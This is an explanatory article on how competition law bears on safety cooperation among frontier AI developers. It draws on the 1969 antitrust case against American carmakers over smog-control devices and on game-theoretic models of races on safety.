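# When cooperation among AI developers on safety becomes collusion against it

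## Background: shared safety work and competition law

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compete for customers, staff and investment, largely by trying to release better models first. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids agreements between rivals that reduce competition among them. This usually does not affect safety work, because a company can make its own product safer without an agreement with its rivals. It becomes a problem when a safety measure would make a company fall behind its rivals unless they adopted it too.

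Delay is the clearest case. Suppose a developer wants three more months to test a model that might help someone attack a power grid. If it waits alone, its rivals release their models, customers switch to them, and a similar capability reaches the public anyway. Every developer might prefer that they all wait, but none wants to wait first. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this as a collective action problem, in which each party does worse by acting well alone. One remedy is a coordinated pause, an agreement among developers to stop or delay training or release, usually until stated conditions are met. But cartels also agree to delay supply, and courts treat few agreements with more suspicion.

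It is hard to measure from outside how much this fear holds developers back. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls it a central factor, while granting that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart. Its writers have a stake in this view, since they worked on their own legislative proposal and favour the Schiff-Banks bill, which would exempt some joint safety work. One good piece of evidence for their view is the testimony of Chris Meserole, who runs the industry's main safety body. He told Congress that its members had talked only cautiously about how to detect distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs) and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all.

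### What developers already do together

That body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Membership* page still lists only those six. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup, as Just Security points out. The Chinese developers and Mistral of France are not members either. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay a release, and it must promise at least three years of funding.

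According to its *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum exists to identify good safety practice, advance the science behind it and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. It does not lobby. Its members fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. That matters legally because a decision by a trade body can count as an agreement among the competitors who run it.

So far the work has been mostly technical. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts or techniques that get round a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, which also mentions plans to try sharing with developers outside the Forum. The Forum's more recent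 *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* gives companies a common way to score how dangerous a jailbreak is, and is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. None of this obliges a member to hold back a model, but Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, still asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under existing antitrust law.

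Some developers also cooperate outside the Forum, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they used only publicly released models and suggests they may have done so because they were worried about regulators. This is a guess, as the two companies also have plenty of commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from each other.

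Governments have also brought developers together. On 21 July 2023 seven companies made promises at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies followed that September. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publishing reports on major releases. The companies also promised to "establish or join a forum" for shared safety standards, and four of the original seven announced one five days after the White House event.

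The White House commitments are voluntary. The text sets no penalty for breaking them, and the companies meant them to last only until regulation covered the same issues. In competition law terms, they are a minimum standard, because each company may promise more than the text requires. The opposite is a cap, a limit that participants agree not to exceed, either at all or before an agreed date.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 go further, at least in their wording. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included China's Zhipu.ai and Musk's xAI, neither of which belongs to the Forum. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would find intolerable. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,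 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits each company, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below that level.

Each company makes this promise to pause only about its own models and sets its own thresholds, and none has to stop because a rival has. In the coordinated pause that Felstead describes, by contrast, a developer whose model fails a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would halt that kind of development until someone had dealt with the risk.

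The Seoul commitments are voluntary too, and compliance has been patchy. The signatories were to publish their frameworks by early 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, only ten of them among the original sixteen signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the leading companies' frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The weakness of individual promises is one reason people look to binding joint ones, which begin to expose companies to legal risk.

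### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Each of these requires two or more parties, so a plaintiff must first show an agreement. A developer that decides alone to delay its model does not break section 1, whatever its reason, but it risks liability if it delays because a rival has promised to do the same.

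OpenAI's charter shows how thin the line can be between a company's own decision and an agreement with a competitor. In it, OpenAI says that if a safety-minded project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead argues that the promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. The promise to assist is harder to treat that way, since the other project would presumably have to accept the help and agree on terms with OpenAI.

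Read literally, section 1 would outlaw most commerce, because every contract restrains somebody. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Standard Oil* (1911) that courts should read the Act "in the light of reason", in the wording of Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*. Courts have since used two main tests.

Under the per se rule, courts treat certain agreements as illegal without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Price fixing is the standard example, and dividing up customers or territories is another. Defendants may not argue that the price they fixed was fair. If a court applied the rule to a coordinated pause, the developers could not defend it by arguing that they were trying to prevent a disaster.

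Courts judge every other agreement under the rule of reason, weighing its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the usual order of argument in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition in a particular market. If it succeeds, the defendants must explain how the agreement helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Developers defending a three-month pause might say that customers got better-tested models. The plaintiff would answer that the developers could have shared their test results and let each company choose its own release date.

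A pause looks like an output restraint, an agreement between competitors to supply less, or later, than they would separately. Felstead and Just Security both warn that a court could treat it that way, and Just Security raises the possibility of per se condemnation. Per se treatment is not certain, however. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a limit on how many football games colleges could televise. It called restrictions on price and output the paradigm of what the Sherman Act prohibits, yet applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its competing members agree on some rules. The Court still ruled against the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had imposed the limit.

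That reasoning is close to the older idea of an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that is reasonably needed for a lawful joint project. In the textbook case, a baker sells a bakery and promises not to open another across the street. Without the promise, nobody would pay much for the business. A limit with no such project behind it is called naked, and naked limits on price or output are the usual targets of the per se rule.

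If two developers test each other's unreleased models for two weeks and agree that neither will release its model until the tests are finished, they can fairly argue that the delay is ancillary to the testing. If they instead agree to wait six months without working together, they have no joint project to justify the delay.

### Who can sue

Several kinds of plaintiff can bring a case independently. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division can bring civil or criminal cases. A criminal violation carries fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases. States can sue under the federal statutes, and most have antitrust laws of their own.

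Private parties can sue as well. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California did so in September 2026, accusing four developers of agreeing to slow down. According to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws, a private plaintiff can win a court order against the practice and treble damages, which are three times the harm suffered. If ten million subscribers each lost $5, the harm would be $50 million and the award $150 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. The plaintiffs can collect the full amount from any one defendant.

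FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* calls that prospect, in many instances, a far stronger deterrent than criminal punishment. This seems right for safety agreements, since prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for secret cartels. It also means that a favorable statement from the Justice Department protects a developer from only one of the parties that might sue it.

### Article 101

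The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Its list of examples includes limiting technical development, which the Sherman Act does not mention. An agreement is a "restriction by object" if it is harmful enough by nature that the authorities need not prove its effects. Unlike under the American per se rule, companies can still defend such an agreement. Under Article 101(3), it is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and does not eliminate competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Private claimants can recover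 their losses, but not treble damages.

### Safety as something firms compete on

Antitrust concerns competition on quality and innovation as well as price, since an agreement to stop improving a product can hurt buyers as much as an agreement to charge more for it. Safety is part of quality, and the companies accepted this in the White House commitments, which describe red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) as "essential for building successful products".

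How hard developers compete on safety depends on who bears the danger. A bank that lets an AI model read its customers' emails will pay for the model that best resists being hijacked by instructions hidden in them. The bank gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop a stranger using the model to design a pathogen, because those protect everybody, whether or not they buy the model. Competition should therefore do a reasonable job of producing the first kind of safety and a poor job of producing the second. An agreement among developers could damage useful competition over the first kind, but it could also supply missing safeguards of the second kind.

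### Three harms

An agreement made in the name of safety can do harm in three ways, and the legal answers differ.

Developers can jointly slow safety work. Suppose five of them agree that none will introduce a new tool for detecting sabotage by AI agents before 2028, so that none has to bear the cost early. This is an innovation restraint, an agreement between competitors to limit or delay technical improvement, and in this case it makes the public less safe. In 1969, the American government accused carmakers of a similar agreement over smog-control devices.

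Developers can jointly delay products, for example by agreeing to hold back every model above a certain level of capability for six months. Buyers then wait longer and may pay more in the meantime. The delay may reduce the risk to the public, or it may only give the companies six more months of revenue from their old models.

Developers can also shut out rivals. The largest could persuade cloud companies to refuse computing power to any developer without a safety certificate, then design a certificate that only a very large company can afford. Lawyers call this a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to deny a rival customers, supplies or access it needs. The companies in the agreement need not slow their own development.

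One agreement can do more than one of these things. A pause on releases lets safety researchers keep working, perhaps with more time than before, but a pause on training may prevent some of that work if they need the larger models to study how those models fail.

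## The American smog-device case

On 10 January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The companies had been working together on car pollution since 1953, and the Department accused them of using that work to delay the pollution-control devices it was supposed to produce. If the Department was right, the companies restrained innovation and left the public breathing dirtier air.

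No court tried the accusation, so most of the detail comes from the government's side. The fullest account is a confidential memorandum in which Justice Department lawyers recommended criminal charges. Congressman Phillip Burton obtained a copy and published it in the Congressional Record (1971). The memorandum is valuable because the lawyers quoted company letters, committee minutes and testimony at length, but they chose the quotations and the companies had no chance to reply in it.

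### The joint programme

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, reproduced Los Angeles's irritating smog in a test chamber by shining ultraviolet light on a mixture of petrol vapour, nitrogen oxides and ozone. Carmakers denied that cars contributed to air pollution until his theory won general acceptance. They then handed the problem to the Association, whose members built 99% of American cars, trucks and buses.

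In late 1953 the Association set up the Vehicle Combustion Products Committee, a group of engineers from the member companies. An Association document described the committee's job as directing "all industry efforts on a non-competitive basis". Robert Van Derveer, who had run emissions work at American Motors, testified that this covered installing and marketing devices as well as researching them.

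The companies cooperated openly. In April 1955 James Zeder, a vice president of Chrysler, said in a speech that competition usually produced the best results, but that companies could sometimes solve a problem of public interest sooner by sharing knowledge and work. At a private meeting of the Association's patent committee that month, a member named Willits questioned how much cooperation would achieve compared with a strictly competitive approach. The committee agreed that joint action was the only satisfactory course "from the standpoint of public relations".

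The companies had little commercial reason to hurry, because a device that cleans exhaust does almost nothing for the person who buys the car. When a Los Angeles County official went to Detroit to ask about exhaust controls, a senior executive asked him whether such a device would sell more cars.

### The cross-licensing agreement

The companies formalized their cooperation in a cross-licensing agreement dated 1 July 1955 and renewed it in 1960 and 1965. Each company let the others use its patents on pollution devices royalty-free, and they agreed to exchange all their technical data on those devices. If a company bought a patent from an outsider for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to pay a share of the cost. The engineers' committee had repeatedly told the patent committee that "no one company should be in a position to capitalize upon" a solution.

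The Justice Department lawyers argued that the free cross-licence removed the companies' reason to hurry, because a company would have to give any good device it invented to its rivals and could get theirs free without inventing anything. That is a fair description of the incentive, but free sharing also lets a good device reach every new car instead of only one company's. Judge Manuel Real, who handled the later suits by states and cities, held in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself.

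According to Real, the companies' cooperation also prevented any of them from releasing information about a finished device, or announcing that it would use one, unless the others agreed. This gave each company a veto over its rivals' progress. The government also alleged that they had agreed to install devices only on uniform dates. Such an agreement is a cap, because it stops any company from installing a device earlier.

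Outside inventors faced something close to a single buyer. If an inventor licensed a device to one company, the agreement entitled the others to the same royalty rate. William Scherer, who managed the Association's patent department, told a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges) that if an inventor accepted ten cents a device from one company, the next would pay no more than ten cents. Scherer thought the inventor would be glad of the extra sales, but one juror concluded that the inventor was "hooked". The agreement's 1955 text also required outsiders to let the joint committee appraise their ideas. The companies changed that clause in 1957, on their lawyers' advice, so that each could consider an outside idea alone.

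### The crankcase devices

An engine leaks some unburned fuel past its pistons into the crankcase, the casing around the crankshaft. Cars of the 1950s released these fumes into the air, where they made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. In 1959 General Motors found that a simple valve could stop them. Military vehicles had used the valve since before the Second World War to keep mud and sand out of their crankcases.

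The cross-licensing agreement did not yet cover crankcase devices. General Motors could therefore have fitted the valve first and gained an advantage, according to the memorandum in the Congressional Record. Instead, the companies amended the agreement in 1960 to cover crankcase and evaporation losses. They fitted the valve to 1961 models in California and to 1963 models in the rest of the country.

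In the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), fifteen states later made much the same allegations as the government. They alleged that the companies agreed in 1961 to hold the valve back outside California until the 1963 models. They said that the companies could have fitted it nationally to the 1962 models, and that at least some had been willing to. American factories built 8.6 million cars in 1966. Output was lower in 1962, but a year's delay would still have put several million cars on the road without the valve.

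A careful company might well try a new part in one state before fitting it everywhere, so a gap between California and the rest of the country is not suspicious by itself. The allegation is serious because some companies were allegedly ready to go sooner, which suggests that the agreement held them back.

Real recorded that plaintiffs in the later suits claimed a longer delay, arguing that the companies could have fitted the valve to their 1960 models. This is harder to believe, since 1960 models went on sale in the autumn of 1959, the year General Motors made its discovery.

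The states also alleged that from late 1962 into 1963 the companies agreed to delay an improved version of the crankcase device, although California's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board had indicated that it would make the improvement mandatory. The later plaintiffs made a similar claim about closed crankcase systems, which let none of the fumes escape. They said that the systems were ready for the 1961 models, but that the companies waited until January 1964 in California and until the 1968 models elsewhere.

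### Exhaust devices for California

Exhaust accounted for 50% to 60% of a car's pollution. In January 1960 a Du Pont chemist, J. D. Ullman, visited Detroit and reported that the carmakers would fit exhaust devices in California only after the state had approved and requested them. He also reported that they had told the state they would need one year from the day it chose a device.

California then passed a law requiring approved exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year. The government alleged that the carmakers had agreed in 1964 to try to delay the controls until the 1967 models, although all the companies could have met the earlier date.

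Time's *Autos* reported that four manufacturers independent of the carmakers had also spent some $20 million developing exhaust devices and won California's approval for all of them. The state approved the devices in June 1964, three of them for factory installation on new 1966 models. Those models went on sale in the autumn of 1965, so the carmakers had the year's notice they had asked for.

The carmakers then offered systems of their own. California approved a system from Chrysler for the 1966 models, followed by systems from General Motors, Ford, American Motors and two smaller companies. The index to General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971) lists these approvals, along with an exemption for 2% of the 1966 vehicles. It also lists a later decision that hurt the independent firms by in effect withdrawing approval from exhaust controls "not developed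 by vehicle manufacturers".

This episode is the best evidence in the case, though it has more than one possible explanation. The carmakers may have known all along that they could meet the 1966 date. Or they may have doubted it at first, then worked much faster once they realized they might have to buy other firms' devices. Chrysler, for one, preferred to modify the engine, a different engineering job from attaching a device to the exhaust. Either way, firms outside the carmakers' agreement were the first to show California what was possible.

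The carmakers still resisted exhaust controls outside California. In January 1965, with the state's deadline approaching, an internal Association paper stated that the industry was not convinced the whole country needed the controls and did not want to start a voluntary programme.

### The decision not to prosecute

Justice Department lawyers wanted to indict the Association, the four companies and several executives. The grand jury gathered evidence for eighteen months but disbanded without returning an indictment, as Judge Jesse Curtis of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The Department then filed a civil suit seeking only an order to stop the conduct. It named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

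The government's two main accusations were that the companies had agreed not to compete with one another in researching, developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and that they had agreed not to compete when buying patents from outsiders.

Burton thought that the government had treated the industry too gently for too long. A criminal case may also have been difficult in practice, because executives had been praising the joint programme in speeches since the mid-1950s and prosecutors could not easily have presented it to a jury as a secret cartel. They would have had to show that a public programme concealed a delay.

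### The 1969 consent decree

The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. On 29 October 1969 Curtis entered a consent decree, a court order that settles a government case on agreed terms, usually without an admission or finding of guilt. The decree's full text is in an appendix to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970).

The decree barred the companies from conspiring to prevent or limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution devices. It also barred them from agreeing with each other, or with any other maker of vehicles or devices, to:

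- delay installing a device, or restrict a company's own choice of date
- exchange "restricted information", meaning confidential technology and unpublished company policy
- cross-license patents that they had not yet acquired
- restrict publicity about research and development
- assess the value of an outsider's patents jointly
- insist that an outsider who licensed one company offer the same terms to the others
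- file certain joint statements with regulators
- refrain from filing individual statements with regulators

The ban on exchanging information still let companies share testing methods, test results from advanced prototypes, and basic research into the causes and effects of pollution. They could not share trade secrets or unpublished technical details that would help a rival develop a device or make it more cheaply.

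The decree also set specific limits on joint statements. American law generally protects rivals who lobby the government together, and the decree let the companies comment jointly on whether a standard was scientifically necessary or how officials should test for it. But without the agency's written permission, they could not jointly discuss whether they could meet a standard, or by when. This mattered because a regulator given the same date by every company has no other estimate to check it against.

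The decree also dismantled the cross-licensing agreement. Each company had to withdraw within 120 days, and had to grant a free licence to anyone who asked for one on the patents it had already shared under the agreement. The Association had to open two years of technical reports to outsiders who agreed to license any resulting patents to the carmakers for a reasonable royalty. These terms let outside device makers use much of what the carmakers had learned together.

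The companies could still do ordinary business, such as buying a rival's product or licensing a specific existing patent. They could also make otherwise lawful agreements with manufacturers that accounted for no more than 2% of world production. The Justice Department could approve other agreements in writing, and it could inspect company records and interview staff to check compliance.

### What nobody proved

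The companies settled before any witness had testified in court, and they admitted nothing. At a hearing in April 1970, Chrysler's lawyer called the accusation "utterly without merit either factually or legally". General Motors' lawyer said the companies had accepted the decree so their experts could get on with solving the pollution problem.

Several states, cities and counties had tried to join the government's case and stop the settlement. They wanted a trial because, if the government won, other plaintiffs could use the judgment as evidence in their own suits for treble damages, but they could not use a consent decree that way. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to let the states and local governments join. It also declined to insist on an admission of liability, because the companies would not have settled on those terms. But it ordered the Justice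 Department to keep the grand jury evidence, so that later plaintiffs could demand it if they showed good cause.

Attorney General John Mitchell defended the settlement by arguing that a trial might take ten years and delay the end of the alleged conspiracy. This was a reasonable argument for people who wanted cleaner cars quickly, but less so for those who wanted to know what the companies had done. Burton complained that the decree had deprived the public of an open trial.

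### The suits by states and cities

In August 1970, fifteen states with a combined population of nearly 66 million asked the Supreme Court to hear their case directly. Three more states joined them. They wanted the Court to order the carmakers to speed up their research and fit effective devices, at the companies' expense, to new cars and those already on the road.

In General Motors' *Supplemental Memorandum in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1971), the carmakers replied that Congress had made such an order unnecessary. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the limits for 1970 allowed. The companies pointed out that Congress had left older cars to the states. In 1963 California ordered owners to fit crankcase devices to used cars, then suspended the requirement two years later.

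Judge Real decided the states' claims in Los Angeles, where he was handling similar suits by cities, counties and groups of citizens. An appeals court had rejected their claims for damages but left Real to decide whether they could get an order making the companies repair the harm. In 1973 he ruled that they could not, and dismissed 34 cases.

Real reasoned that antitrust law exists to protect competition. The smog came from cars the companies had sold in open competition with each other, so an order to clean up old cars would abate a public nuisance without restoring competition. The plaintiffs' own lawyers had also told him that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy" on pollution control, so there was little competition left to restore.

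To decide the legal question, Real assumed that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices they already knew about or could readily produce, so the ruling did not clear them. The plaintiffs did not set out to prove any specific delay, and the dates they gave for the crankcase valve therefore remained untested. They also conceded that no conspiracy had prevented other firms from making or selling devices.

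This is a discouraging precedent for anyone harmed by slow safety work. Under Real's reasoning, a plaintiff could prove that rivals agreed to delay a safety device and still get no order to repair the damage, because antitrust remedies are meant to restore competition and the damage may be of another kind.

### The companies' defence

The carmakers could fairly say that the government had wanted them to cooperate. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, reporting on the suit, noted that the federal government had encouraged them to develop pollution devices together. California officials had commended the four companies for their contributions to the state's programme. The companies also told Real that they might have met many frustrations and failures if they had worked separately. A shared patent saves every other company the cost of inventing the same thing again.

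However, encouragement to develop devices together did not permit the companies to agree to delay them, and the defence does not explain why companies that share research must also introduce devices on the same date. Real also called the joint efforts "less than spectacular" and noted that each company claimed major contributions of its own, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that they needed each other.

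The lack of demand for pollution controls is a better point in the companies' favour. The Justice Department's own lawyers accepted that most people would rather do without them than pay for them. If so, competition for customers might not have produced clean cars quickly either. But once California required approved equipment, regulators could set an earlier deadline for every company if one had a working device. An agreement to move together could prevent that even if no buyer cared about smog.

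### Relaxing the decree in 1981 and 1982

The bans on exchanging restricted information and filing joint statements were due to expire after ten years unless the government persuaded the court to continue them. In August 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed not to renew them, and the court approved. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the public had had no say.

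Judge Curtis agreed with the Center and set the approval aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981). The Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act required the Department to first publish a statement explaining the change and its likely effect on competition, discuss the alternatives, and invite public comment. Curtis also ordered the companies to describe their communications with federal officials about relaxing the decree.

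A year later he approved a broader revision, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The companies still could not conspire to hold back devices or agree to delay them, but they could carry out otherwise lawful joint research and development, and the ban on exchanging restricted information was gone. That ban had hindered joint engineering projects even when nobody meant to delay anything. The judgment gives no reason beyond the public interest, but its terms suggest that the court wanted to remove this obstacle. Carmakers later ran joint engineering projects lawfully.

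Other bans were replaced by a duty to notify the government. If the companies agreed to share future patents, restrict publicity, assess an outsider's patents jointly or demand equal terms from outsiders, they had to send the Antitrust Division a copy of the agreement. The Division's silence did not count as approval, and it could still sue over the agreement. The companies could again file joint statements with regulators on any aspect of a standard, but they could not agree to give up filing their own. A company that thought an earlier date was possible could therefore still say so. The whole judgment expired after five years, in November 1987.

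### Telling joint research from joint delay

Honest joint research can look much like the conduct alleged in this case, because in both, rivals pool their data, share patents and compare test results. The difference is in what each company may do with the results. If the carmakers had only been doing research together, General Motors could have told its rivals about the crankcase valve in 1959 and fitted it to its own cars as soon as the valve was ready, but if the government was right, it had to wait for the other companies.

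An honest project also lets its members contradict each other in front of regulators and lets outsiders sell to one member without dealing with all of them, both of which make a joint delay harder to hide.

The written terms of an agreement may not show which kind it is. The 1957 amendment let each carmaker consider outside inventions by itself. But the memorandum in the Congressional Record quotes minutes from 1959 in which the Association's patent committee reaffirmed that members were not to meet outsiders, without exception, until the outsiders had signed a form allowing joint appraisal. When Harold Lipchik, an executive at Chromalloy, tried to sell the carmakers one of the independent exhaust devices in 1964, a Ford engineer suggested that he sign the form and present to the Association first.

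## Why rivals may agree to go slowly on safety

A carmaker that proved a smog device worked could earn money from it, but the proof also gave regulators a reason to make every carmaker fit one. A game between two firms shows how this could lead them to agree to hold back. Its numbers are illustrative, not taken from the case.

### Two games with the same payoffs

Suppose two carmakers each have a working device and must decide whether to show it to regulators. If only one firm shows it, that firm earns 80 from early sales and royalties. If both do, each earns 40. But once either firm shows it, the government makes the device compulsory, and complying costs each firm 60. So if neither shows it, both get 0. If only one does, it gains 80 − 60 = 20 and its rival loses 60. If both do, each gets 40 − 60 = −20.

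Each firm does better by showing the device, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps quiet, showing earns 20 instead of 0. If the rival shows, showing loses 20 instead of 60. So both show it, and each loses 20. They would be better off agreeing to keep quiet, but then the public would go without the device.

Now suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to skip the last month of safety tests and release a model early. An early release brings in 80, or 40 each if both rush. If either rushes, a serious accident becomes more likely, and the expected cost to each of them, through lost customers and emergency restrictions on the whole industry, is 60. The payoffs are the same as before, so both developers rush and each loses 20. Both would gain from an agreement to finish testing, which this time would also protect the public.

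| What the firms do | Firm A | Firm B | Public, smog device | Public, AI race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | No device | Tested models |
| Only A goes ahead | 20 | −60 | Cleaner air | More risk of an accident |
| Both go ahead | −20 | −20 | Cleaner air | More risk of an accident |

Developers with a collective action problem would gain from solving it, but outsiders may gain or lose. A court that knew only the firms' payoffs therefore could not tell agreements that help outsiders from agreements that harm them.

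Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, studied a more general version of the smog game, in which regulators cannot easily tell whether a firm has cleaned up enough. They proved that firms gain from jointly cleaning less only if one firm's clean-up raises the penalties its rivals expect. This can happen because regulators hesitate to punish a whole industry, a clean firm has a reason to report a dirty one, or a clean firm makes the others look suspicious. They applied the model to German diesel cars and estimated that the extra pollution from the collusion left society €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off. A court that asked only whether customers had lost would have missed this harm, because by the same estimates customers gained from the collusion, as did the carmakers.

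### Testing the argument for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI developers may need to cooperate to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. They pointed out that the usual pressures on companies to make safe products are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a disaster could cost more than any company could pay. If the first company to release also gets the largest reward, each company has a reason to cut testing, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

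They worked out when a company would cooperate anyway by comparing its expected payoffs, given the probability p that its rival cooperates. In the AI race above, holding back is worth −60(1 − p), while rushing is worth 20p − 20(1 − p). Rushing is better at every value of p, so even a developer certain its rival would hold back would rush. A penalty of 30 for rushing would make holding back the better choice whenever p was above one half.

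Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the other company will cooperate
- a larger gain when both cooperate
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for a company that takes advantage of a cooperative rival
- a larger loss when neither cooperates

All five would help a cartel too. The carmakers' cross-licensing agreement, for example, reduced both the gain from inventing a device alone and the loss from being left behind. The list therefore helps explain why an agreement would hold, whether or not the agreement is harmful.

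Askell and colleagues recognized this problem, noting that a price war is also a collective action problem for companies but mostly benefits customers. They worried about races that leave safety below both what is best for society and what the companies would prefer. This is a good test, and the smog game fails it because competition there produces more pollution control than the firms want.

Whether AI companies would profit from agreeing to invest less in safety probably depends on which companies are competing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several firms, which compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, so they would invest less if they coordinated to maximize it. But the provider may invest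 too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. The analysis includes only one provider, so it does not settle what happens when several frontier developers compete.

The argument for cooperation also depends on coming first being a real advantage. Askell and colleagues conceded that companies which enter a market later often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research. But Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, judged that the advantage of being first was high for the most capable models, although a leader had to keep investing heavily to maintain it. They also suggested that a more concentrated industry might take better account of safety risks, but with the usual harms of monopoly, such as higher prices and restricted supply. An agreement among competitors can bring the same benefits and harms without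 a merger.

Developers might sometimes slow down without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, each slows down out of self-interest. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

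But the firms in this model care only about their own profits. A risk too small to slow them down could still be unacceptable to everyone else, which leaves some role for an agreement or regulation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future gains, the risk that each developer imposes on the others, and the contest for position. An agreement could address the shared risk and the contest, but even a developer with no rivals could be too impatient.

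A promise to hold back also needs someone to enforce it. Askell and colleagues compared self-regulation in the American chemical and nuclear power industries and reported that the nuclear programme generally had the better reputation. They suggested this may be because the official nuclear regulator could monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. In the AI race above, such a sanction would be the penalty for rushing.

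### When joint budgets increase research

Firms can also cooperate on the research itself. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) shows when setting research budgets together leads two rivals to do more research. The model concerns research that makes a product cheaper to produce.

Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. If a firm does x units of research, its own cost per item falls by x and its rival's falls by b times x. The spillover, b, is the share of one firm's findings that helps the other. It is 0 if the findings stay secret and 1 if the rival gets their full benefit. The firms compete for sales even when they set their research budgets together.

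For a numerical example, suppose that the price falls by 1 for every extra item the firms sell between them, that x units of research cost 2x² (a research cost parameter of 4), and that the keenest customer would pay 100 more than an item initially costs to make. Firm 1 then sells

q₁ = [100 + (2 − b)x₁ + (2b − 1)x₂] / 3

where x₁ is its own research and x₂ is its rival's. Its profit before paying for research is q₁².

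The term (2b − 1) is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. Each unit of that research lowers firm 1's cost by b, but it also lowers the rival's cost by 1, which makes the rival a stronger competitor. A firm's own cost affects its sales twice as much as its rival's cost does, so the net effect is 2b − 1, which is positive only when b is more than one half.

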